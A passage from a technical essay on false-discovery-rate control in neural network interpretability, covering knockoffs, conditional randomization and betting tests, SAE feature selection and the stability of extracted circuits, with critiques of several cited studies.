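Small errors add up over observations. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 100 variables, and no single observation can contribute more than 0.001 to the sum. Barber and colleagues also show that every $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is then below 0.14 with probability at least 99%, so the FDR at $q = 0.1$ is at most about 12.5%. If an observation can contribute up to 0.01, the bound rises to about 42%. Collecting more outcomes also makes the bound worse, unless the estimate of the distribution improves too. If the variables are normal and each depends directly on at most $s$ others,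 the researcher needs far more than $n s \log^2 m$ observations of $X$ to estimate the distribution well enough, though these observations don't need outcomes.

The bound covers the worst case over every possible statistic $W$, including those designed to detect flaws in the knockoffs. It can't be improved much in general, because Barber and colleagues also construct a selection procedure that would control the FDR if the estimated distribution of $X$ were right, but whose FDR exceeds $q$ by nearly as much as the bound allows when the estimate is wrong. For a particular statistic, the excess may be smaller. *ARK* (2023), a later study of approximate knockoffs, describes a result in which a statistic that better captures how $Y$ depends on $X$ compensates for errors in the distribution of $X$.

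### Testing one variable at a time

The *conditional randomization test* uses the same knowledge to produce a p-value for a single variable. The researcher computes an importance statistic $T_j$, then redraws the column $X_j$ from its distribution given the other variables, keeps everything else fixed, and recomputes the statistic. After repeating this many times, the researcher computes the p-value from the real statistic's rank among the redrawn ones, using the same formula as for Jiang's random directions. The p-value is valid because, under the null, the real column is another draw from the same distribution.

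This test has no minimum list length, since Holm's method can report a single variable. But as in all permutation tests, the number of redraws limits how small a p-value can be. For BH at 0.1 to report three out of 144 variables, each variable needs at least 479 redraws, or about 69,000 computations of $T$ in total, while knockoffs need one fit. That is impractical if each computation means training a network. It takes much less computation if the researcher trains one model on separate data and uses its accuracy as the statistic, because each redraw then requires only new predictions. Using BH also means having to consider dependence between the p-values, which knockoff+ avoids.

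### Different lists from the same data

Knockoffs are random draws, so two researchers with the same data and the same code can report different variables. The 1/q minimum makes this worse, because a list of ten can become empty if a second set of knockoffs turns one large statistic negative. Training a neural network adds more randomness.

A natural remedy is to repeat the analysis and keep the variables selected in at least half of the runs. This can at most double the expected number of false discoveries, because any null variable it keeps must have been a false discovery in at least half of the runs. But it might remove more true discoveries than false ones, so it isn't guaranteed to keep the FDR below $q$.

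Averaging a weighted score over repeated runs keeps the FDR at or below $q$. In each run, a variable that knockoff+ selects gets the score $m/(1 + N^-(\tau))$, and every other variable gets 0. The researcher averages these scores over the runs and reports the $k$ variables with the highest averages, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th highest average is at least $m/(kq)$. Each false discovery adds $1/k$ to the FDP, and $1/k$ is at most $q/m$ times that variable's average score. By the coin argument, the null variables' scores have an expected sum of at most $m$, so the FDR is at most $q$. With a single run, this rule returns the ordinary knockoff+ list.

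### Knockoffs with neural networks

Most work that combines knockoffs with neural networks tests which input variables predict an outcome. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) found that feeding variables and knockoffs into an ordinary network often gave almost no power. DeepPINK adds a first layer that joins each variable only to its own knockoff. The pair's two weights start equal and compete during training, and the importance score combines their final values with the weights of the later layers.

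The simulations had 1,000 observations and between 50 and 3,000 correlated normal variables, with a target of $q = 0.2$. When the outcome was a cubic function of a weighted sum of ten variables, DeepPINK found at least 98% of the ten however many variables there were, with an average FDP between 0.02 and 0.13. The ordinary network found none of them with 200 or 400 variables. On linear data with 400 variables, the ordinary network's average FDP was 0.29, above the target, but each of these figures comes from only 20 repetitions.

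DeepPINK controlled the FDR in these simulations even though the robustness theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem assumes an estimate of the variables' distribution that doesn't depend on the data being analyzed, but Lu and colleagues estimated the distribution from those data. Their applications are harder to judge. One concerned HIV mutations, which are either present or absent, so knockoffs built for normal variables cannot match their distribution. For one drug, all 18 mutations that DeepPINK selected were on a list of mutations associated with treatment. In another application, they looked for nutrients and gut bacteria related to body-mass index, using 301 variables from only 98 people.

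*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) extended the approach to interacting pairs of inputs, whose joint effect is not a sum of separate effects. It scores every pair among the originals and knockoffs, then estimates the number of false pairs as the number of high-scoring pairs with exactly one knockoff, minus the number with two. The estimate works if at least one member of a false pair is irrelevant, because replacing that member with its knockoff gives a comparable pair. It fails if both inputs matter separately but don't interact, because no pair with a knockoff scores as high.

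That failure appeared in simulations with ten known functions, each with 30 inputs, ten of which mattered. Standard interaction scores did not keep the FDR below the target of 0.2. The FDR fell well below the target after Chen and colleagues divided each pair's score by the geometric mean of its two members' individual scores. The correction is plausible, but it is supported by these simulations rather than by a coin-flip proof.

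In data on gene regulation in fly embryos, DeepROCK reported 17 interactions between proteins at $q = 0.1$. Nine were on a list of well-established interactions, and three more were in a database. Chen and colleagues explain the other five as indirect, as when A interacts with B and B with C. But the method's own definition counts a pair with no direct interaction as a false discovery, which would make five of the 17 (29%) false. In mortality data from 14,407 Americans, one version of the method reported only seven pairs, which is possible at $q = 0.1$ because its threshold has no "+1".

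*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diamond, which replaces this correction with a procedure that removes each input's separate effect from the pair's score. Diamond also works with transformers and tree-based models. On the same ten functions, it kept the FDR below 0.2 for every type of model, but it did not control the FDR without the new procedure. Permutation p-values also failed to control the FDR, with both BH and BY. Since BY allows any dependence between p-values, the p-values themselves must have been invalid.

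Chen and colleagues report that Diamond still controlled the FDR with knockoffs that were meant to be invalid, made by shuffling each input separately. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because the simulation draws all its inputs from the same uniform distribution, apparently independently, and shuffling independent inputs produces valid knockoffs. A test of robustness would need correlated inputs, such as weight and blood pressure.

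Using the wrong input distribution to build knockoffs probably caused the failures in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026). They score each weight in a network by the penalty needed to push it to zero, then compare the total for each variable with the total for its knockoff. One version trains the network ten times and takes a majority vote. Their knockoffs match only the variables' correlations. With normal inputs and $q = 0.1$, the average FDP reached 0.29 in the main simulations, which had only ten runs per setting, but stayed at or below 0.10 in a supplementary set. When the supplementary inputs came from a skewed gamma distribution and the outcomes had three classes, the average FDP exceeded 0.10 in 30 of 35 combinations of method and setting, again reaching 0.29. These counts exclude two settings that list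 at least as many relevant variables as there are variables in total, an evident error. Liao and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee exact control for such distributions. If the gamma inputs were independent, as the inputs in the main simulations were, a fresh draw from the same distribution would have been a perfect knockoff.

Their threshold also lacks the "+1". On a breast cancer dataset with 30 variables, they set $q = 0.01$ and reported between 2 and 21 variables, depending on the version. Knockoff+ needs at least 100 discoveries at that level, so with 30 variables it would always have returned an empty list.

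### What matters in the world and what a model uses

These methods train a network to learn about the data. The null hypothesis for an HIV mutation concerns drug resistance, and the network only computes $W$. If the knockoffs are valid, the FDR guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The guarantee therefore gives no information about which inputs an existing model relies on. A hospital's risk model might ignore a measurement that predicts the disease, or use one that adds no information about it.

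To study an existing model $f$, an auditor can take its output as the outcome, $Y = f(X)$. The null $X_j \perp f(X) \mid X_{-j}$ then means that the output doesn't depend on input $j$ once the other inputs are known. The auditor can test this null with knockoffs by fitting a second model to predict $f$'s outputs from the inputs and their knockoffs. The conditional randomization test also works and needs only a record of inputs and outputs.

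As with heads, an auditor who can run a deterministic model freely needs neither test to show that it uses an input at all, because it is enough to change the input and see the output change once. Statistical tests are useful when the auditor has only logs, when the model samples its answers at random, or when the claim is about the average size of an effect. In the last case the auditor needs a margin null and repeated interventions.

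An auditor can also test by betting, and decide when to stop based on the results so far. For each new case, the auditor redraws $X_j$ given the other inputs and checks whether the real or the redrawn value fits the model's output better, according to any score chosen beforehand. Under the null, the two values are interchangeable, so (ties aside) each wins half the time. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half the current total on the real value each time, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20 units, but if the null is true, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

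The input in such a test can also be a concept, such as whether a photograph shows stripes, if the auditor can resample the concept realistically given everything else in the picture. With many inputs, the final amount of money from each input's test can replace that input's average score in the rule for combining knockoff runs. Each amount has an expected value of at most 1 under its null hypothesis, so the same proof keeps the FDR at or below $q$.

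### Inputs that the auditor generates

An auditor who writes the program that generates a model's test inputs knows their distribution exactly, which is never true of patients' measurements or ordinary text. Then $Q_j = P_j$, every $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is zero, and the FDR bound is exactly $q$. Candès and colleagues list this among the cases that suit their method and give the sensitivity analysis of climate models as an example.

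Suppose an auditor tests GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts with six random parts: two different names, which of them occurs twice, a place, an object and a template. If the last four are independent of everything else, a fresh draw of each is a valid knockoff. The two names depend on each other because they can't be equal. For "Mary" and "John", the sequential algorithm first draws a knockoff for "Mary", say "Sally", from all names except "John". It then draws a knockoff for "John" from all names except "Mary" and "Sally". If the program that generates the prompts chooses names uniformly, these draws satisfy the swap condition exactly.

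With only six variables, however, knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$ would never select any of them. The conditional randomization test is a better choice. With Holm's method at 0.05, it needs at least 119 redraws of each part. GPT-2 small doesn't have to run again, because its recorded outputs stay fixed.

The guarantee covers only prompts from the auditor's program. In ordinary text, a place and an object often go together, and a model may respond to combinations that independent draws rarely produce. The auditor could generate correlated parts instead, but would lose some power and still have to choose the correlations. The model's output is also unlikely to be exactly independent of any of the six parts, just as a head's effect is unlikely to be exactly zero, so rejecting independence for the place would not show that the place noticeably affects which name the model prefers.

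## Knockoffs applied to features inside a network

Liao and colleagues use knockoffs only for inputs. They also delete a chosen share of the hidden weights, those with the lowest scores, and with them whole neurons. They don't compare these weights with knockoffs, so they don't control the error rate of the deletions. Knockoffs are harder to make for hidden activations than for prompts an auditor writes, because nobody knows the activations' joint distribution. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, by Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar, makes knockoffs for hidden activations and presents itself as the first use of the method in mechanistic interpretability.

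### 129 features for the sentiment of film reviews

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, which people had labeled as positive or negative, through the small language model Pythia-70M. The SAE at layer 3 has 32,768 features, too many for a stable estimate of their covariances from so few sentences. Enkhbayar therefore kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and made a knockoff of each, treating them as jointly normal. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero predicted the labels from the features and their knockoffs. The statistic $W_j$ was the absolute value of feature $j$'s coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient. At $q = 0.1$ the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features reached it.

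The arithmetic is consistent. The knockoff+ rule requires

$$\frac{1 + N^-(0.158)}{129} \le 0.1,$$

so at most 11 features can have had a statistic of −0.158 or lower. In fact there must have been exactly 11, barring ties. Knockoff+ uses the smallest cut-off that qualifies, so the next statistic in order of size must have been a negative one that pushed the fraction above 0.1, and with ten or fewer negatives it could not have done so. The estimated FDP is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

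Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average over repetitions, so keeping it below 10% does not guarantee that at most 10% of a single list are false positives.

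### Features that are usually zero

The paper's abstract says that FDR control depends on the usual model-X assumptions, with a normal distribution used to approximate the real one. Its introduction claims control "regardless of the underlying distribution". That claim can't be right, because, as *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) notes, no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution and also has more than trivial power. Knockoffs avoid this problem only because the researcher supplies the distribution of the variables.

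A normal distribution fits SAE features poorly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest statistic is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its knockoff contains normal noise and is almost never exactly zero, so the two columns are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails. The robustness bound of Barber and colleagues then allows an FDR of up to 100%, because $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is infinite for a null feature with exact zeros.

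That is a worst case over all possible statistics. A logistic regression makes little direct use of exact zeros, but it can still produce a false discovery. Suppose the label depends on whether feature A is active, and feature B is active exactly when A is, always at the same strength. B adds no information about the label once A is known, so B's null hypothesis is true. But A's strength varies, so the regression predicts the label better from B than from A. A normal knockoff of B keeps B's correlation with A but loses B's on–off pattern, so it predicts the label worse than B does. B then gets a positive statistic and may be falsely selected. Using more sentences as data would make this error more likely.

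The covariances are also uncertain. Enkhbayar estimated 131,328 variances and covariances from the same 4,096 sentences used for the selection. This step needs no labels, so Enkhbayar could have used other film reviews instead.

The knockoffs may also have been very close to their originals, which would reduce power. Enkhbayar's algorithm uses a single number $s$ for all features, and the correlation between feature $j$ and its knockoff is $1 - s/\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the feature's variance. The algorithm adds 0.002 to every variance, then sets $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, up to a maximum of 0.95. The paper doesn't report the value of $s$. The added 0.002 ensures only that $s$ is at least 0.004, and a single pair of near-duplicate features would bring it close to that minimum. A feature with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of about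 0.996 with its knockoff.

Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, compared with at most 256 expected if every null were true and the knockoffs were valid. The regression therefore often distinguished features from their knockoffs. This may be because the features carry information about sentiment, or because the knockoffs lack the features' zeros and other nonlinear patterns.

### What the list leaves out

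Enkhbayar interprets the 383 unselected features as noise, which doesn't follow even if the knockoffs are valid. Knockoff+ limits false discoveries but not the number of relevant features it misses. Two features that carry the same information about sentiment can also both go unselected, because neither adds information once the other is included.

The paper describes features with strongly negative statistics as "actively misleading". In the knockoff method, however, a null feature's statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a negative value is an ordinary result for such a feature. The paper also reports that the selected features' average statistic is 5.4 times the average size of the others' and treats this as evidence of clean separation. Splitting the statistics at a cut-off always produces some separation. If all 512 came from a normal distribution centered on zero,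 the ratio for the top 129 would still be about 2.

All the results come from one random seed, and new knockoffs would change every statistic. A single extra feature with a statistic at or below −0.158 would raise the estimate to 13/129, just over the 0.1 limit, and force a higher cut-off.

### Predicting a label and changing an output

Enkhbayar's study uses a person's judgment of the sentence as the outcome and does not use Pythia's output, so the method could select a feature even if no later layer responds to it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features may not be causally important, but elsewhere calls them "computationally relevant".

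Using the model's own output as the outcome would be an improvement, but it still wouldn't show the effect of intervening on a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for every score computed only from observed activations and outputs, which includes knockoff statistics. Their proof adds a term to the function that turns activations into an output. The term is zero for every activation pattern the prompts produce, so the data and all the scores stay the same, but it can have any slope in directions the prompts don't cover. The observed data are therefore consistent with any effect from an intervention that moves the activations in such a direction.

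This matters in practice because interventions often move activations in unexplored directions. Steering, for example, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in small groups with the same task, answer and length, and found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations differed.

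Guo and colleagues also tested how much association and intervention diverge in four language models. They scored SAE features with a method that accounts for dependence between features and selected them with BH. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Ablating the highest-ranked of the 39 selected features barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, but they found a similar pattern in a wider comparison. In 28 comparisons between selected features, the feature with the largest steering effect ranked first by selection score only three times, and first by an estimate from the model's gradients 16 times.

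### When the other components determine a component

Even with better knockoffs, the conditional null can be true of a component that the behavior depends on heavily. Suppose a researcher tests components from several layers together, and they include everything that a certain head reads, such as the complete residual stream at an earlier layer. The head's output is then a function of the other components, $M_e = f(M_{-e})$. Given their values, $M_e$ is constant and therefore independent of any outcome $Y$, so the conditional null $M_e \perp Y \mid M_{-e}$ is always true for this head.

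The swap condition then leaves only one possible knockoff. Exchanging $M_e$ with $\tilde M_e$ must not change the joint distribution, so

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\tilde M_e = f(M_{-e})\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(M_e = f(M_{-e})\big) = 1.$$

The knockoff equals the original on every prompt, so exchanging the two columns leaves the data unchanged. The exchange must also flip the sign of $W_e$, so $W_e = 0$. Knockoff+ reports only components with positive statistics, so it will never report this head, even with unlimited data. This avoids a false discovery, since the null is true, but the procedure has no power to find a head that the model relies on.

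Later components usually determine earlier ones too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer with smooth activation functions almost surely gives every prompt a different internal state. A layer's complete state, at all positions in the text, therefore identifies the prompt and so determines every other activation in the model. If the tested components include the complete states of two layers, each component lies outside at least one of those layers, and that layer's state determines it. Every conditional null is then true, and valid knockoffs can't select anything.

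The theorem has exceptions, such as models with quantized weights (rounded to a few possible values) or activation functions with kinks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers store rounded ones. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and never found two prompts with the same state, so the exceptions seem to matter little in practice.

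Determinism causes a similar problem for causal graphs. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on circuit analysis, explains that the usual rules for reading independence off a graph fail when each neuron is a function of the layer below. It suggests factored space models, which define independence differently, as a possible replacement.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model whose state consists of two numbers that are always equal. The model's output copies one number and doesn't use the other.

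| Test | Number the output copies | Unused duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Does it correlate with the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it add information to the other number? | No | No |
| Does changing it alone change the output? | Yes | No |

Only the intervention shows which of the two numbers the model uses. The conditional null holds for both, so a valid knockoff analysis would report neither.

### Components of a single layer

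Enkhbayar's features all come from one layer, where the network doesn't compute any of them from the others. Even without such computation, the other components can determine a component's value exactly. Layer normalization, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, subtracts the average of a state's entries, so each entry equals minus the sum of the others before the model rescales them. Similarly, a head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so each weight can be calculated from the others.

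The other components can also exactly determine the one being tested because text is discrete. If no two prompts in the study's distribution give the other components the same values, those values identify the prompt and therefore determine the value of the component being tested. This probably holds for ordinary activations, since leaving out one of several hundred entries should rarely make two prompts look the same. It is less certain for SAE features, because two prompts that leave all the other features at zero would be indistinguishable. But seven of the ten features with the highest statistics in Enkhbayar's study are active on more than half of the sentences, so two sentences should rarely match on all 511 other features. The conditional null is then true or nearly true of every feature, and on a strict reading most or all of the 129 discoveries are false.

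Few researchers would want such a strict reading. A regression can't work out which sentence it was given from the decimals of an activation, and what matters for power is how well the other features predict a feature in practice. Let $R_j^2$ be the share of its variance that a linear combination of the others predicts. The covariance matrix of originals and knockoffs can't have negative eigenvalues, and it follows that any valid knockoff must satisfy

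$$\operatorname{corr}(X_j, \tilde X_j) \ge 2R_j^2 - 1.$$

If the other features predict half of a feature's variance, its knockoff can be uncorrelated with it. If they predict 90%, the correlation must be at least 0.8, and at 99% it must be at least 0.98. Power therefore falls gradually as features become more redundant, and reaches zero only when the others determine a feature completely.

Enkhbayar's regression comes closer to testing whether a feature improves a *linear* prediction of the label, given the other 511 features. That is a sensible question, but a feature can improve the linear prediction even if the exact conditional null is true. The knockoff proof covers only the exact null, so the 10% error rate doesn't carry over to the linear version.

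### Groups, single layers and added noise

One possible fix is to test groups of similar features together. The swap condition then has to hold only when a researcher swaps a whole group with its knockoffs, so a knockoff no longer has to track its original's near-duplicates so closely. But the researcher could then claim only that a group matters, not which of its members do. At $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ would also have to report at least ten groups or none.

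Grouping doesn't help when the components outside a group exactly determine those inside it. This happens whenever the outside components identify the prompt, so the group's only valid knockoff is again a copy. Treating each layer as a group therefore fails, because the complete state of any other layer determines that layer's state.

Testing one layer at a time avoids the dependence between layers, but it makes the minimum list length more of a problem. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so at $q = 0.1$ knockoff+ would have to report at least 10 of the 12 or none. Combining the lists from separate layers can also raise the error rate. If no component in any of 12 layers matters and each layer independently has a 10% chance of producing a list, the chance of at least one list is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, and every component listed would be false. The score-averaging rule for repeated knockoff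 runs can be adapted to pool the layers' scores and control the FDR of the combined list, but with 12 layers of equal size that list would need at least 120 components.

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test only about 20 user-chosen concepts, such as "tail" or "paws", against an image classifier's own predictions. The concept scores and the prediction are all functions of the same internal representation, which has hundreds of dimensions. Fixing all but one of the scores leaves most of that representation undetermined, so the remaining score can still vary. The researcher must still estimate that score's distribution given the others, but this is far easier for 20 concepts than for thousands of features.

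The drawback is that a rejection depends on which concepts the user chose. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* warns that replacing the conditioning variable with a summary of it generally doesn't preserve conditional independence. If a classifier recognizes dogs by their fur and no concept on the list covers fur, "tail" may look important only because dogs with visible tails also show more fur.

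Adding noise to the recorded activations restores some variation to every component, but it also changes the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a researcher adds independent noise to both numbers in Guo and colleagues' example. Two noisy measurements predict the output better than one, so each number now adds information beyond the other. Both conditional nulls become false, including the one for the duplicate that the model ignores. How easily a test detects this depends on how much noise the researcher chose to add.

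### Randomized interventions

Noise is more useful if the researcher adds it while the model is running, because the later layers then respond to it. The same idea works with ablation. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on many indirect object prompts and, on each one, ablates every head independently with a probability of 5%. About seven of the 144 heads are off at a time. Let $A_e$ be 1 if head $e$ is off and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is

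$$A_e \perp Y \mid A_{-e},$$

which means that switching off head $e$ doesn't change the distribution of the logit difference, whichever other heads are off.

These switches are independent of each other and have a known distribution, so a second random set that the researcher draws but never applies to the model provides exact knockoffs. Later heads' outputs still depend on earlier heads, but the switches don't, so the determinism argument no longer applies. Knockoff+ then controls the FDR at $q$ whatever regression the researcher uses to compute $W$. The design can also detect a backup head that matters only when another head is off, which ablating heads one at a time would miss.

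Few heads have an effect of exactly zero, which remains a problem for this method, so it suits SAE features better. Its results also depend on the replacement values and on the 5% rate at which heads are switched off, because a head's effect may change when more of the others are off.

A researcher who intervenes on the model can also test features without knockoffs. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) runs a betting test for each SAE feature, comparing the model's output with and without the feature. The bettor's final amount of money is called an e-value. The e-BH procedure then selects features using the same cut-off, $m/(kq)$, as the score-averaging rule for repeated knockoff runs. This procedure controls the FDR no matter how the e-values depend on each other.

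On the indirect object task, Khera tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small at an FDR of 0.05. The procedure reported six, so each needed an e-value of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05)$, or about 297. If every win multiplied the bettor's money by 1.5, reaching 297 would take 15 wins in a row. Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found no features in the same data.

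That comparison doesn't show why the knockoffs failed. At $q = 0.05$, knockoff+ reports either no features or at least 20, so if Khera used it at that level and only about six features matter, it would usually report none even with perfect knockoffs. The two methods also test different null hypotheses, since a feature can affect the output when ablated and still add no information beyond what the other features provide. In a synthetic test where Khera knew which features mattered, the ablation method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found features with larger effects more often.

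Researchers can also use interventions to estimate the size of an effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the average result of patching or ablation under a stated distribution of interventions. The intervals remain valid even if the researcher uses incoming results to decide when to stop, or directs later interventions toward suspected failures. The researcher can then compare an interval with a margin chosen in advance, instead of testing whether the effect is exactly zero.

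## Stability selection and the variation of circuits under resampling

Khera's betting tests and Asiaee's intervals apply to components that a researcher already decided to test. But most circuits come from a search, which may return different edges when repeated on new prompts. An edge that appears in one run and is missing from the next is a doubtful discovery. Stability selection, a method from 2008, uses this idea to bound the expected number of false selections.

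### How much circuits change with the data

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 edges have 128 distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 72/128, or 0.56. If they share 89 edges, the index is 0.80.

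Méloux and colleagues measured this overlap in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B. They created 100 bootstrap samples by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset, and reran Hanna and colleagues' version of edge attribution patching on each. They then did the same with freshly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average index over all pairs of circuits. In the verb agreement task, the model must follow a singular subject with a singular verb.

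| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
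| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Bootstrap samples gave less consistent circuits than fresh datasets, which is odd because average scores from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. The experiments therefore probably differed in more than how the prompts were drawn. The circuits' accuracy also suggests this. For the indirect object task in the base Llama model, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. The figure of 0.56 is therefore not a clean estimate of sampling noise.

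Some of the variation comes from the scores of individual edges. When computed exactly, an edge's score often has a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Méloux and colleagues found that with the fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is precise enough to detect the edge's effect but not to rank the edge among others of similar size. If a method keeps the top 200 edges and many edges near the cut-off have effects within 10% of each other, which of them it keeps depends on chance.

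More data should reduce this kind of noise, and it does in image models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits for each image class at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 images, and found that larger datasets gave more consistent circuits.

More accurate scores also help make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the problem to Hanna and colleagues' method, which multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path from the corrupted to the original input, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The method gives a score of 1, although the change raised the output by 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change at that step,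 which gives 2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, their circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and often more.

### Settings, templates and the 0.8 guideline

Changing the method's settings can also produce a different circuit from the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven settings with the most typical of the seven. The circuit from one setting had an overlap of 0.086 with the most typical circuit on the greater-than task, and the circuit from another had an overlap of 0.071 on the indirect object task.

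These circuits were very small. The greater-than circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so an index of 0.086 means they shared three. The indirect object circuits had nine and six edges and shared one, and every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The greater-than result is more troubling, because the two circuits were almost equally accurate, with errors of 20% and 19%. One possible reason they overlapped so little is non-identifiability, where several incompatible circuits fit the evidence equally well.

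Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, which were made with many combinations of settings. Of those 464 edges, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits. Four were in more than 80% according to the list of frequencies, but the number in a caption is seven.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They describe this as a tentative guideline that needs wider discussion. Of the eight combinations in the table above, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement would pass.

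A fixed minimum is harder for small circuits to meet than for large ones. If two six-edge circuits differ in a single edge, their index is 5/7, or 0.71, and they fail. Circuits that contain every edge in the model always pass. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) adjusts for size by dividing the index by its expected value for random edge sets of the same sizes. On the indirect object task, its circuits from different random seeds had an index of only 0.53, but that was about 205 times the chance value. In a typical pair, 93% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one, so the circuits differed mainly in size.

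Wording can matter much more than the paraphrase results suggest. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb agreement prompts, and they computed each circuit from a whole dataset, which can average over such differences. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase it in countless ways.

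Low overlap doesn't always mean that circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its extractions on the same kind of input and found an average overlap index of 0.80 in its smallest model but only 0.39 in its largest. It found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. Circuits with similar overlap can also differ in how well they transfer. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the circuits for two variants of one task had an overlap index of 0.46. On one variant, the other variant's circuit was 39% faithful, compared with 93% for the variant's own circuit. The gap was much smaller in the other direction, at 96% compared with 108%.

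### Rerunning the search on half the prompts

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use repeated runs to decide which discoveries to report. Applied to a circuit, their method has four steps:

1. Choose a discovery method and the number of edges $q$ it will keep, for example the 200 edges with the largest average patching effect.
2. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement, and run the method on them.
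3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Report every edge that the method kept in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, for example 90%.

They tried this on data about vitamin production in bacteria, which recorded the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes, so that the other 4,082 could be related to the vitamin only by chance. A standard regression method, tuned in the usual way to predict well, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the method selected them on random halves of the samples, at least four of the six unshuffled genes ranked clearly above all the shuffled ones.

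Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines "circuit stability" as the rank correlation between edge effects on different parts of a task, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and uses it to predict how well a model generalizes. Unlike stability selection, which has a similar name, this measure involves no selection or error rate.

### A bound on the number of false selections

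Let $p$ be the number of candidate edges and $V$ the number of irrelevant edges that the procedure reports. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

for any $\pi$ above one half, under two assumptions. One is that the irrelevant edges are *exchangeable*, meaning that relabeling them would not change the joint distribution of which ones the method keeps. The other is that the method is no worse than random guessing, so that relevant edges make up at least as large a share of the edges it keeps as of all candidates. They call exchangeability "perhaps stronger than one would wish" but regard the assumption about guessing as harmless.

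For a model with 32,000 edges, $q = 200$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is

$$\frac{200^2}{0.8 \times 32{,}000} = 1.56,$$

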